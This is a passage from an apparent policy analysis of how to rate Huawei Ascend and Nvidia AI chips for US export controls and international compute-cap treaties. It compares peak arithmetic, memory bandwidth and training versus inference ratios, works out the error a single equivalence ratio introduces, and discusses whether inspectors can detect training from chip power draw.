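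The result for the 910B depends on which source one uses for its peak performance. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 376 TFLOP/s, while Huawei's software platform implies 295 TFLOP/s for the 910B3 variant.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM) | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| 910C, package | 752 | 12,032 | 0.76 |
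| 910C, one die | 376 | 6,016 | 0.38 |
| 910B, peak from Blablová and Rahman | 376 | 6,016 | 0.38 |
| 910B3, matrix units only | 295 | 4,720 | 0.30 |

CSET found four 910B models, with TPP ranging from 4,480 to 6,400, or 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100's. A treaty that gave the Ascend 910B a single rating could therefore be off by a fifth or more for some of these chips.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. These chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the 8-bit peak gives almost the same TPP as the 16-bit one. TPP therefore doesn't reflect the H100's ability to train in FP8, which the 910C lacks. The 910C's TPP is still 0.76 times the H100's even when the H100 trains at twice its 16-bit speed.

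Since October 2023, the rules have also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimeters. The original rule of October 2022 restricted only chips that exceeded both a processing limit and a limit of 600 GB/s on their links to other chips. Nvidia stayed within that rule by slowing the H800's links to 400 GB/s without reducing its processing speed. The Commerce Department then dropped the link limit and added performance density. The new measure covers small chips that stay under the TPP limit but do as much arithmetic for their size as a restricted chip, because a buyer could otherwise combine several of them.

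Density can't serve as the unit of a cap, because a thousand H100s have the same density as one. It does avoid the confusion between dies and packages, though, because a 910C package has twice the TPP of one of its dies but the same density.

### The H20

The 2023 rule restricted any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also restricted data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits.

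*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the H20's arithmetic performance at about 15 percent of the H200's. It counts 1,495,352 H20s as 223,658 H100-equivalents, which implies an 8-bit peak of 296 TOP/s, a 16-bit peak of 148 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100, so its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2.

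The rule didn't count memory bandwidth, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it on the H20. The chip has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s, both more than the H100. In training, where arithmetic is the limit, an H20 is about 0.15 times as fast as an H100. In decode, where speed depends on the bandwidth for reading the weights and the KV cache, it is up to 1.19 times as fast, which is about eight times the training ratio.

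ChinaTalk's article describes the H20 as arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models. By the roofline rule, the H20 has the advantage when batches are small, or when the chips spend most of their time reading long conversations from the KV cache, which batching doesn't speed up. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 tokens per reading of the weights, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. At 96 tokens per reading, the H20 would do the multiplications by the weights at less than half the H100's speed.

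The H20 also distorts estimates of national capacity. Nick Corvino's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published in ChinaTalk, puts China's total at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nearly 1.5 million H20s make up only 8 or 9 percent of that total. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips would count as about 1.8 million H100s.

In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, or a combination of the two. In effect, the department had started to regulate bandwidth, with the H20 as the threshold rather than a general formula. The requirement froze Nvidia's orders, and according to Blablová and Rahman, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned President Trump of a $5.5 billion loss. In July, Nvidia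 announced that it would receive licenses to resume sales.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, included a memory bandwidth limit in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Its default had been to deny licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

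The table compares several chips with the two limits. The figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the company Introl. The table includes Huawei's chip only for comparison, because the rule covers exports from the United States.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Ascend 910C, package | 12,032 | 3,200 | Yes |
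| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X, which the Bureau names along with the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies. The Bureau appears to have chosen the limits to fit particular products, not by estimating how much bandwidth is dangerous.

Still, the current rule is a precedent for rating a chip on two quantities. Under the 2022 rule, a manufacturer could avoid restrictions by cutting whichever of two quantities its customers needed less. A chip now has to stay under both limits, so a chip whose memory is too fast is restricted even if its arithmetic is slow.

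The definition of memory bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and its working memory, whether or not that memory is in the same package. Exporters must count any of this traffic as memory bandwidth if they don't count it as link bandwidth, so a manufacturer can't hide some of it by connecting the memory in an unusual way. Exporters must also report link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule doesn't limit these.

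The limits on TPP and memory bandwidth don't correspond neatly to training and inference. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* links TPP to faster and cheaper training, but it also says memory bandwidth makes it possible to train larger models and helps with memory-intensive designs such as MoE. The rule is therefore a weak precedent for separate training and inference ratings.

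The rule also provides no way to add up different chips. It limits shipments of a product to China to 50 percent of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States, measured in aggregate TPP. Because both totals cover the same product, the TPP per chip cancels out and the result is the same as counting chips. Exporters therefore never have to decide how much extra bandwidth makes up for lower arithmetic performance, but anyone setting a cap on a mixed stock of Ascend and Nvidia chips would have to.

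The H20 would easily pass both technical limits, but the quantity limit keeps out another chip like it. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, the quantity limit effectively rules out chips made only for China, because it caps exports there at half of a chip's American sales, and these chips have none.

The rating method seems not to have changed since. At the end of October 2026, City News Service's *Iluvatar CoreX's New GPU Matches Nvidia H200 in Inference Tests* still referred to the H200 as the benchmark for chips approved for export to China. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. That affects who can use the chips, but not how the department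 rates them.

### Treaty drafts and other proposals

Proposals for international limits would cap either the operations in a training run or the capacity of a stock of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, proposes the first kind of limit, a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold. Such a limit needs no equivalence ratio in principle, because a multiplication counts the same on any chip. But inspectors who can see only which chips a developer has, and for how long, still need to estimate how many operations those chips could have done.

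The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses both kinds of limit. Its four authors work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the prohibition would start at 10^23.

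The proposal defines an H100-equivalent as capacity "equal to one NVIDIA H100 SXM accelerator, 990 TFLOP/s in FP16", or a TPP of 15,840. Specifying the SXM version avoids confusion with the slower PCIe card. Any group of connected chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. The proposal lists CloudMatrix384 as an example. Its TPP of about 4.6 million is about 18 times the limit.

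The definition does not distinguish between workloads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, matter in training, but consider operations per second more important. That is reasonable for their purpose, because the agreement mainly limits training. They chose 16 H100s partly because that many would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The agreement deals with workloads separately, by having inspectors check what the chips in declared facilities are doing.

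The definition allows 21 packages of the Ascend 910C outside declared facilities, or between 39 and 56 of the 910B, depending on the variant. The two sides would not get equal training capacity, however. The estimate that 16 H100s would need a week assumes FP8 and 50 percent utilization. At the same utilization, 21 packages of the 910C limited to 16-bit training would need about 15 days.

This happens because, in the draft, Scher and colleagues count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one when they total the operations in a training run, while TPP counts it as half. An H100 training in FP8 can therefore use up the operations budget at twice the rate implied by its H100-equivalent rating, but a 910C can't.

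The definition leaves a much larger gap for inference. A group of 107 H20s would also stay within 16 H100-equivalents, but it would have a total memory bandwidth of 428 TB/s, compared with about 54 TB/s for 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues wouldn't necessarily object, since they want people to be able to keep running existing models. They say controlling inference as well would require more invasive measures.

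The line between training and inference is less clear than it was. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the scores they receive. Writing those answers is decode, a stage of inference, so chips with fast memory could do a significant part of the training. They also warn that new methods that make much better use of inference would be a major risk to the agreement.

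A mistake in the definition could be hard to correct, because the United States and China could each veto changes proposed by the technical body. China would have a reason to block a new formula that raised the count of Ascend chips relative to Nvidia's, and the United States would have a reason to block the opposite change.

In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked the US Commerce Department to limit China's total AI computing capacity to 10 percent of America's. ChinaTalk reports that his letter takes memory and network bandwidth into account as well as peak arithmetic. The proposal is for an export limit, not a treaty, but it raises the problem that the January 2026 rule avoids. To compare the two national totals, the department would have to either combine arithmetic and bandwidth in one unit or keep a separate total for each.

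### How Epoch AI converts Chinese chips

Many published estimates of China's computing capacity rely on data from Epoch AI. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the dataset, which covers Huawei, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's data page, *AI chip sales*, converts each chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations (FP8 or INT8) by the H100's.

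For a 910C package this is 1,504 ÷ 1,979, or 0.76 again. If the count accepted only FP8 and not INT8, the 910C would score zero. The 0.76 ratio is fair for inference, which Huawei ran in INT8, but for training it overstates the 910C against an H100 that uses FP8.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference, all measured in H100-equivalents. Using one unit for all three causes little trouble when companies mostly own similar Nvidia chips, but it works less well for comparing a fleet of H100s with one of H20s or Ascend chips.

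The unit also gives odd results for Huawei's newer hardware. Epoch AI calls the Ascend 950 Huawei's most powerful chip but rates it at roughly half an H100, while a 910C package comes to 0.76 of an H100. The description would be right per die, since one 910C die comes to 0.38. The 950DT version has about 1.2 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so an arithmetic count far understates its potential in decode, as it does for the H20.

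On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as comparing hardware "beyond FLOP/s". *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 more. The estimate reflects memory, links between chips and low-precision formats as well as arithmetic. The index rates one GB300 as equal to eight H200s, although Blablová and Rahman's peak FLOP/s figures for the underlying chips differ by a factor of only about 2.5.

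The index is still calculated from specifications. It leaves out software maturity, and when Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. There is little reason to assume that Ascend chips would fall short by the same proportion, so the error may not cancel in a ratio of Ascend to Nvidia performance.

### The case for counting peaks

Inspectors can establish peak arithmetic performance from the chip alone. This is a large advantage for a treaty, because a state would be reluctant to let them monitor the owner's workloads or see its models. CSET calculates the 910B's peak by multiplying 8,704 operations per cycle for each core by the number of cores and the clock speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires independent laboratories to confirm the TPP and memory bandwidth of chips before export, and the laboratories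 can do this by testing a sample from each batch.

But a laboratory can't confirm a chip's peak just by running it. According to Blablová and Rahman, tests by SemiAnalysis found that H100s reach 700 to 750 TFLOP/s in plain matrix multiplication, about 70 to 75 percent of their theoretical maximum. A benchmark result therefore gives only a lower bound on the peak. To calculate the peak itself, inspectors would need the number of cores and the clock speed. Huawei's technical documentation gives these for the 910B, but not always consistently. CSET found two clock speeds for one model and a figure for another that it considers an error.

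Counting peak performance also avoids rewarding poor software. If a cap used measured speed, a state could lower its count by submitting slow programs for the test, and inspectors would have trouble proving that faster ones existed. In the comparison of 910Cs and H100s by Chen and colleagues, tuning the Ascend program raised the training ratio from 0.23 to 0.50 without changing the chips' peak performance. A cap based on the first figure would have missed more than half of the capacity.

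Measured ratios are also easy to misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the H200 is far better at training than any chip available in China, but it cites an inference figure, the 60 percent for the 910C attributed to DeepSeek. Blablová and Rahman take 60 percent of the H100's theoretical peak and conclude that the 910C reaches about 593 TFLOP/s, or 80 percent of its own maximum. If the H100 actually delivers 700 to 750 TFLOP/s, the same ratio gives only 420 to 450. A TPP figure leaves less room for such mistakes because it doesn't depend on a workload.

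Even a rough count of peak performance can correct a mistaken impression of how two chips compare. Corvino writes that the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training, but the 910C's TPP is five times as high. The Shenzhen training run supports the TPP ranking. Each 910C package there did about 257 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, assuming a peak of 752 TFLOP/s, while an H20 can't exceed 148 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format.

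Chipmakers can manipulate peaks too. Huawei's top peak rose by 80 TFLOP/s from the first Ascend 910 to the 910B, according to CSET, and a quarter of that rise came from Huawei's decision to start counting vector operations. Under a cap, Huawei would instead want to count as few operations as possible. A treaty can deal with this by defining which operations count, as the TPP formula partly does by excluding the "sparse" peaks that Nvidia advertises.

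*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that an operation on one accelerator may not be the same unit of work as an operation on another. Its example is a FuriosaAI chip whose basic operation does more computation for each piece of data it fetches than ordinary matrix multiplication does. The objection is weaker for Ascend and Nvidia chips, because both do most of their AI work as matrix multiplication. The example also concerns how often a chip must access memory, which is more a reason to rate memory separately than to distrust the count of operations.

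More seriously, a count based on peak performance encourages manufacturers to improve whatever it leaves out. Nvidia did this twice. The H800 had faster arithmetic than the 2022 rule was meant to allow, and the H20 had faster memory than regulators anticipated when they wrote the 2023 rule. A cap that counted only TPP would give Huawei a similar reason to build inference chips with less arithmetic and more memory bandwidth. This would be harder for Huawei than it was for Nvidia, because high-bandwidth memory is, according to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

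## How much error would a single equivalence ratio put into a cap?

If, as an illustration, a 910C package delivers 0.45 of an H100's performance in training and 0.90 in inference, any single ratio will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.41 for one of the two. The extremes of the published figures allow anything from no gap between training and inference to a nearly threefold one. The comparisons closest to like for like suggest that the inference ratio is 1.1 to 2 times the training ratio, so the smallest achievable error would be between 5 and 41 percent.

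### The ratios side by side

The table expresses each result as the fraction of an Nvidia chip that one 910C package is worth.

| Source | Job | Nvidia chip | Ratio per package | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Training, large MoE | H800 | 0.33 | One 910B is a sixth of an H800, doubled |
| The same two reports | Training, large MoE | H800 | 0.41–0.49 | 910B result scaled up by peak arithmetic |
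| *SLAI T-Rex*, tuned | Training, large MoE | H800 | 0.57–0.75 | MFU times a peak of 752 TFLOP/s, compared with DeepSeek-V3's training |
| He and colleagues, tuned | Training, 1 billion parameters | H100 | 0.54 or 0.69 | Two 910B3s, or the same MFU on a 910C |
| Chen and colleagues, tuned | Training, small models | H100 | 0.67 | None, if they counted packages |
| Claim attributed to DeepSeek | Inference, unspecified | H100 | 0.60 | None, if it refers to a package |
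| Zuo and colleagues | Inference, DeepSeek-R1 | H800 | 0.84–0.85 | None |
| Zuo and colleagues | Inference, DeepSeek-R1 | H100 | 0.89–0.90 | None |

The 0.33 figure is probably too low because it treats a 910C as two 910Bs, and each 910C die has a higher peak than a 910B3. Scaling by peak at equal MFU gives 0.41 to 0.49. The same choice between 910B and 910C dies explains the two values for He and colleagues' test. If their Ascend device was a 910B3, two of them equal 0.54 of an H100, and if it was a single 910C die, the full package equals 0.69.

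The widest gap is between Huawei's 0.90 for inference and the 0.33 for training, a ratio of 2.7. If we instead pair the 0.60 for inference attributed to DeepSeek with He and colleagues' 0.69 for training, the 910C would do slightly better in training than in inference. Neither pairing is fair. The first takes its inference figure from a tuned 910C system and its training figure from an older chip on a slower network, compared with H800s that had the advantage of FP8. The second pairs an undocumented and probably early inference result with carefully tuned training of a very small model.

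The fairest comparison uses the two studies of CloudMatrix384. Both ran large DeepSeek MoE models on 910Cs with well-tuned software, and both Nvidia figures come from DeepSeek's own H800s. The decode ratio is 0.84 and the training ratio is 0.57 to 0.75, so they differ by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The training ratio may still be too favorable to Ascend, because DeepSeek's rate is an average over a whole run, while the Shenzhen team's MFU probably covers only steady operation.

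For small jobs on H100s, Chen and colleagues' 0.67 and Huawei's 0.90 differ by a factor of 1.3. Comparing the Pangu result, scaled by peak, with the decode ratio of 0.84 gives a factor of 1.7 to 2. A true gap of 1.1 to 2 is therefore plausible, and the illustrative values of 0.45 and 0.90 give a gap at the upper end of that range.

Using H800s in place of H100s probably narrows the gap a little. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's account of the hardware behind the model, during training the company avoided splitting layers across chips because of the H800's slower links, and communication occupied up to 20 of each chip's multiprocessors, the blocks that do its computing. In live inference, the network cards handle the traffic between experts and leave the multiprocessors free. An H100's faster links should therefore give it a larger advantage over an H800 in training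 than in inference, though the paper doesn't measure the difference.

### From a ratio to an error

Let C be the cap in H100-equivalents, r the equivalence ratio, t the training ratio and i the inference ratio. A state that owns only 910Cs may hold C ÷ r packages. Measured in H100s, these deliver

training capacity = C × t ÷ r

inference capacity = C × i ÷ r

The cap is accurate for a job only if r equals that job's ratio. The table shows this for a cap of 100,000, with t = 0.45 and i = 0.90.

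| Equivalence ratio | Packages allowed | Training capacity | Inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (inference ratio) | 111,111 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.76 (peak arithmetic) | 131,579 | 59,211 | 118,421 |
| 0.64 (geometric mean) | 157,135 | 70,711 | 141,421 |
| 0.45 (training ratio) | 222,222 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

A chip can't do training and inference at the same time, so the two capacities are alternatives. A rival state with 100,000 H100s has a capacity of 100,000 for either job. At a ratio of 0.90, the Ascend state matches its rival in inference but can train only half as fast. At 0.45, it matches its rival in training and has twice the inference capacity. Changing the ratio moves the error from one job to the other, but the Ascend state's inference capacity, measured in H100s, is always double its training capacity.

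Better software can make a ratio wrong after the parties have agreed on it. If a cap equivalent to 100,000 H100s had used the ratio for the Shenzhen team's system before tuning, the tuned software would have raised the permitted chips' training capacity to that of about 293,000 H100s, with no extra chips for an inspector to find. Few operators will gain that much, because the team started from an open-source recipe it had not yet adapted to the machine.

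The inference ratio also depends on software, and software improvements don't always favor Ascend. Zuo and colleagues raised decode throughput by 9.4 percent at their chosen batch size by splitting each batch in two, so that one half could compute while the other communicated. They cite a 35 percent gain from the same technique on H100s, which otherwise spend more time waiting because the network between their servers is slower. If the whole 35 percent applies to the H100 result in their comparison, removing the technique from both systems would change the ratio from 0.89 to about 1.10. A cap negotiated before Nvidia's users adopted the technique could therefore have rated the 910C above the H100.

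### The single ratio with the smallest worst error

If the parties don't know whether the chips will do training or inference, they can minimize the larger of the two errors by setting the ratio to the geometric mean of t and i (the square root of their product).

Take the error as a factor, so that delivering twice the cap and delivering half of it both count as 2. For any r between t and i, the error is r ÷ t in training and i ÷ r in inference. Multiplying them gives

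(r ÷ t) × (i ÷ r) = i ÷ t

which doesn't depend on r. If both errors were smaller than √(i ÷ t), their product would be smaller than i ÷ t, which is impossible. The larger error is therefore at least √(i ÷ t). It equals that minimum when the two errors are the same, which requires r² = t × i, or

r = √(t × i)

Choosing r below t or above i doesn't help, because one of the errors is then larger than i ÷ t itself.

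If the ratio is 0.45 in training and 0.90 in inference, the geometric mean, 0.636, is too high for training and too low for inference by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, in each case. The ordinary average, 0.675, is slightly worse, with an error of a factor of 1.5 in training and 1.33 in inference.

The next table applies the formula to several pairs of ratios. The last column shows the worst error if the cap uses the peak arithmetic ratio of 0.76 instead.

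| Training ratio | Inference ratio | Best single ratio | Worst error | Worst error at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 1.69 |
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.30 |

The second and third rows are the two ends of the CloudMatrix384 pairing. If the CloudMatrix384 evidence is right, simply counting peak arithmetic adds little error compared with using the best possible ratio. It is a poor choice only if Ascend's training ratio is below about a half.

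The geometric mean is best only if the parties care equally about both kinds of error. A cautious negotiator may care more about capacity that the cap misses than about capacity it overcounts. To keep actual capacity at or below u times the cap in every job, the ratio has to be at least i ÷ u. With i = 0.90 and u = 1.2, that is 0.75, almost exactly the peak arithmetic ratio. At that ratio, the Ascend state gets only 60 percent of the training capacity that the cap nominally allows, because its training ratio is 0.45.

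### Weighting the ratio by use

Another option is to weight the training and inference ratios by how much of each job the chips are expected to do. If a package spends a share w of its time on training, its average worth in H100s is

r = w × t + (1 − w) × i

An even split of the package's time gives 0.675 in the example. The parties would have to define the split carefully, though. A package that divides its time evenly does only a third of its work in training, because it is half as productive there. If the even split refers to work, measured in the H100-hours each job would take, the formula becomes

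r = 1 ÷ (w ÷ t + (1 − w) ÷ i)

and the ratio is 0.60. The two readings of "half training, half inference" allow 148,148 and 166,667 packages under the same cap.

A trustworthy value for w is also hard to find. The GPU-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* leave out earlier research and test runs, and the report has no figure for serving the model afterward. Past shares may be a poor guide, because models that reason at length before answering need much more inference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could help enforce agreements about their own use, called it unclear how much this would change the allocation of compute.

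Even a correct estimate of w wouldn't stay correct, because an owner can switch a 910C between training and inference. At a ratio of 0.675, a state that uses all its packages for inference has the equivalent of 133,333 H100s, a third more than the cap allows. If the parties recalculated the weights each year from observed use, the owner could train during the measurement to lower the ratio, which would allow it more packages, and then move them all to inference. Running inference during the measurement and training afterward would be less attractive, because it would raise the ratio and reduce the number of packages allowed.

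An owner of both brands can get more compute than the cap counts without changing its overall mix of training and inference. Suppose two states each have a cap of 100,000 H100 equivalents, and the ratio is 0.675. The first owns 100,000 H100s and uses half for training and half for inference. The second owns 50,000 H100s, which it uses for training, and 74,074 Ascend packages, which it uses for inference and which the cap counts as another 50,000 H100s. Both states have 50,000 H100s for training, but the second has the equivalent of 66,667 for inference, compared with the first state's 50,000. The *Financial Times* reported this division of work at DeepSeek, and any company with both kinds of chip has a commercial reason to adopt it even without a cap.

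Reinforcement learning can also shift the ratio, because it includes a step that generates answers, and the inference ratio applies to that step. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the speed of this step a critical bottleneck. If an H100 would spend half its time generating answers and half updating the model, the 910C's ratio for the whole job is 0.60 instead of 0.45. A state could therefore exceed the expected training capacity even if it used its chips only for training.

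Owners can also design models around their chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports simulations of two designs that differed only in the number of experts per layer. The design with 256 experts had 14.4 percent lower inference throughput on Ascend than the one with 240. Huawei didn't simulate Nvidia chips, so this doesn't show how much the inference ratio would change. But a developer under a cap could search for the designs that get the most from a chip the rule undercounts.

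### Which side each error favors

A high ratio favors the state with Nvidia chips, so China would have reason to argue from training results and the United States from inference results, and each could cite real measurements. Huawei's published performance claims would weaken China's case, because the better Huawei says its chips are, the more H100s each one should count for, so a cap might give Huawei a reason to publish less.

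The error is smaller for a state with a mixed stock. If Ascend chips make up a share s of its counted capacity and the rest are H100s, then for a job with ratio x

actual capacity ÷ counted capacity = 1 + s × (x ÷ r − 1)

If Ascends make up 40 percent of the count and the ratio is 0.64, capacity is 12 percent below the count when all the chips train and 17 percent above it when they all run inference. The error grows with Huawei's share of China's chips, so a ratio that seemed accurate enough when the parties signed could become a problem later even if the chips and software don't change.

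The purpose of the cap determines which error is more dangerous. If the aim is to stop a state from training much more capable models, a ratio close to the training ratio gives both sides roughly equal training capacity, and the extra inference capacity may be acceptable. If the parties also worry about how many copies of a powerful model a state can run, a ratio that doubles its inference capacity leaves a serious gap.

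### How much error a cap can tolerate

Conversion errors matter less if the parties are already unsure how many chips exist. Suppose outside estimates of a state's stock could be wrong by a factor of 1.3. If the counting and conversion errors were independent and random, the logarithm of the total error would be the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. A conversion error of 1.21 would then raise the total from 1.3 to only 1.38, while an error of 1.41 would raise it to 1.54. On that basis, a ratio accurate to within 20 percent would be good enough for a cap that relies on outside estimates.

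That is too optimistic about a state that wants to evade the cap, because such a state chooses both what to hide and how to use its chips. In the worst case, the two factors multiply, so a state with 1.3 times its declared stock, all of it running the job that the cap undercounts by a factor of 1.41, would have 1.84 times the permitted capacity. Inspections would reduce only the first factor, so if inspectors can count the packages in every data center almost exactly, nearly all the remaining error comes from the ratio.

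The tolerable error also depends on how the limit works. If a cap is meant to make a certain training run take at least a year, an error of a factor of 1.41 cuts that to eight and a half months, and a factor of 2 cuts it to six. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty can tolerate more error because its thresholds for approving and prohibiting training runs are a factor of 100 apart. A limit that compares two countries can tolerate much less. For a state with only Ascend chips, using the geometric mean would turn John Moolenaar's proposed limit of 10 percent of American capacity into about 7 percent for training and 14 percent for inference.

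## Would separate ratings for training and inference work better?

Separate ratings would remove the error of a single ratio if inspectors knew which chips were training and which were running finished models. Experiments from 2026 suggest that inspectors could often use a chip's power draw to tell which it was doing, though the experiments used only Nvidia chips. The larger problem is reinforcement learning, which usually spends most of its time generating answers, so much of what counts as training looks like inference from outside. Rules that ignore how owners use their chips avoid this problem, but they still apply a single ratio to a state with only one kind of chip.

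### Four ways to count

This example again uses a 910C package worth 0.45 of an H100 in training and 0.90 in inference, and a rival state with 100,000 H100s. The table shows how many packages each design would allow a state that owns only 910Cs. The last two columns give the capacity of those packages, in H100s, if all of them were used for training or all for inference.

| Design | Limits | Packages allowed | All training | All inference |
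|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two caps, declared use | 50,000 H100s for each job | 166,667 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Two caps, every chip counts in full | 100,000 H100s for each job | 111,111 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| One cap, each chip at its best workload | 100,000 H100s | 111,111 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Component limits | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links of 100,000 H100s | about 104,700 | 47,100 | 94,200 |

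Separate caps for training and inference treat both states equally if both declare their chips' uses truthfully. The owner assigns each chip to one job, and the chip counts only against the cap for that job. The Ascend state may hold 111,111 packages for training and 55,556 for inference, matching a rival with 50,000 H100s for each. But inspectors have to check what every chip is doing as well as how many there are. If a state secretly trained on chips it had declared for inference, the Ascend state's training capacity would rise from 50,000 H100s to 75,000 and its rival's to 100,000, because an H100 has the same rating for both jobs. Secretly running inference on training chips would favor the Ascend state, whose inference capacity could reach 150,000 H100s, three times its limit.

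If every chip counts in full against both caps, a state gains nothing by switching chips between training and inference. Each 910C package adds 0.45 to its owner's training total and 0.90 to the inference total, however it is used, so inspectors only have to count packages. But for a state with only 910Cs, the cap it reaches first makes the other irrelevant. With both caps at 100,000, the inference cap limits the state to 111,111 packages, as a single ratio of 0.90 would, and leaves it with half its rival's training capacity. Raising the inference cap to 200,000 would allow 222,222 packages, as a single ratio of 0.45 would.

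Having separate caps for training and inference makes a difference mainly for a state that combines chips with opposite strengths, and such a state can exploit the caps. Suppose a training chip is worth 1 H100 in training and 0.5 in inference, and an inference chip is worth 0.5 in training and 1 in inference. If each cap is 100,000 H100s, the state can own 66,667 of each chip. By using the training chips only for training and the inference chips only for inference, it gets as much work as 133,333 H100s would do, a third more than a rival with 100,000 H100s gets.

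Rating each chip at its best workload closes that gap. Both chips in the example then count as 1, and the owner may hold only 100,000 in total. For H100s and 910Cs, the result is the same as with two full caps of equal size. Inspectors again only have to count chips, but someone must first find each chip's best workload. For the 910C, that might be fast service, which has no published ratio. A manufacturer could also get a lower rating for its chip by holding back its best software until after the rating.

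Component limits don't require rating chips for any workload. The parties would cap a state's total arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, for example at the totals for 100,000 H100s. The arithmetic limit alone would allow about 131,600 Ascend 910C packages. The link limit would allow about 114,800, based on the 784 GB/s per 910C in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Memory bandwidth is the tightest limit, at about 104,700. Inspectors would need only the number of chips and their specifications, and new software wouldn't change the totals.

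However, component limits overstate the capacity of a chip whose software uses its hardware poorly. Under these limits, a 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 in arithmetic, though it delivers only 0.45 in the example. Link totals are also hard to interpret, because Huawei's and Nvidia's fast links connect very different numbers of chips. An owner could also exploit the limits by using separate chips specialized for prefill and decode. A general-purpose chip leaves much of its arithmetic idle in decode and much of its memory bandwidth idle in prefill, so a specialized fleet can do more work within the same totals.

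### Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Training can be recognized from a chip's power draw, mainly by a brief dip during the optimizer update at the end of each step. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits the update. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other activities. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen.

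They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways: splitting up the optimizer update, slowing the chip down, mixing in decoy inference, and mixing decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for every disguise except the one using LoRA, where it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. But they wrote that rule specifically to catch the LoRA disguise, and a determined state would look for others.

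Disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in these tests. If Ascend chips slowed by as much, the 55,556 inference packages in the declared-use example would add hidden training equivalent to 7,700 to 18,000 H100s instead of 25,000. The state would still exceed its training limit by 15 to 36 percent.

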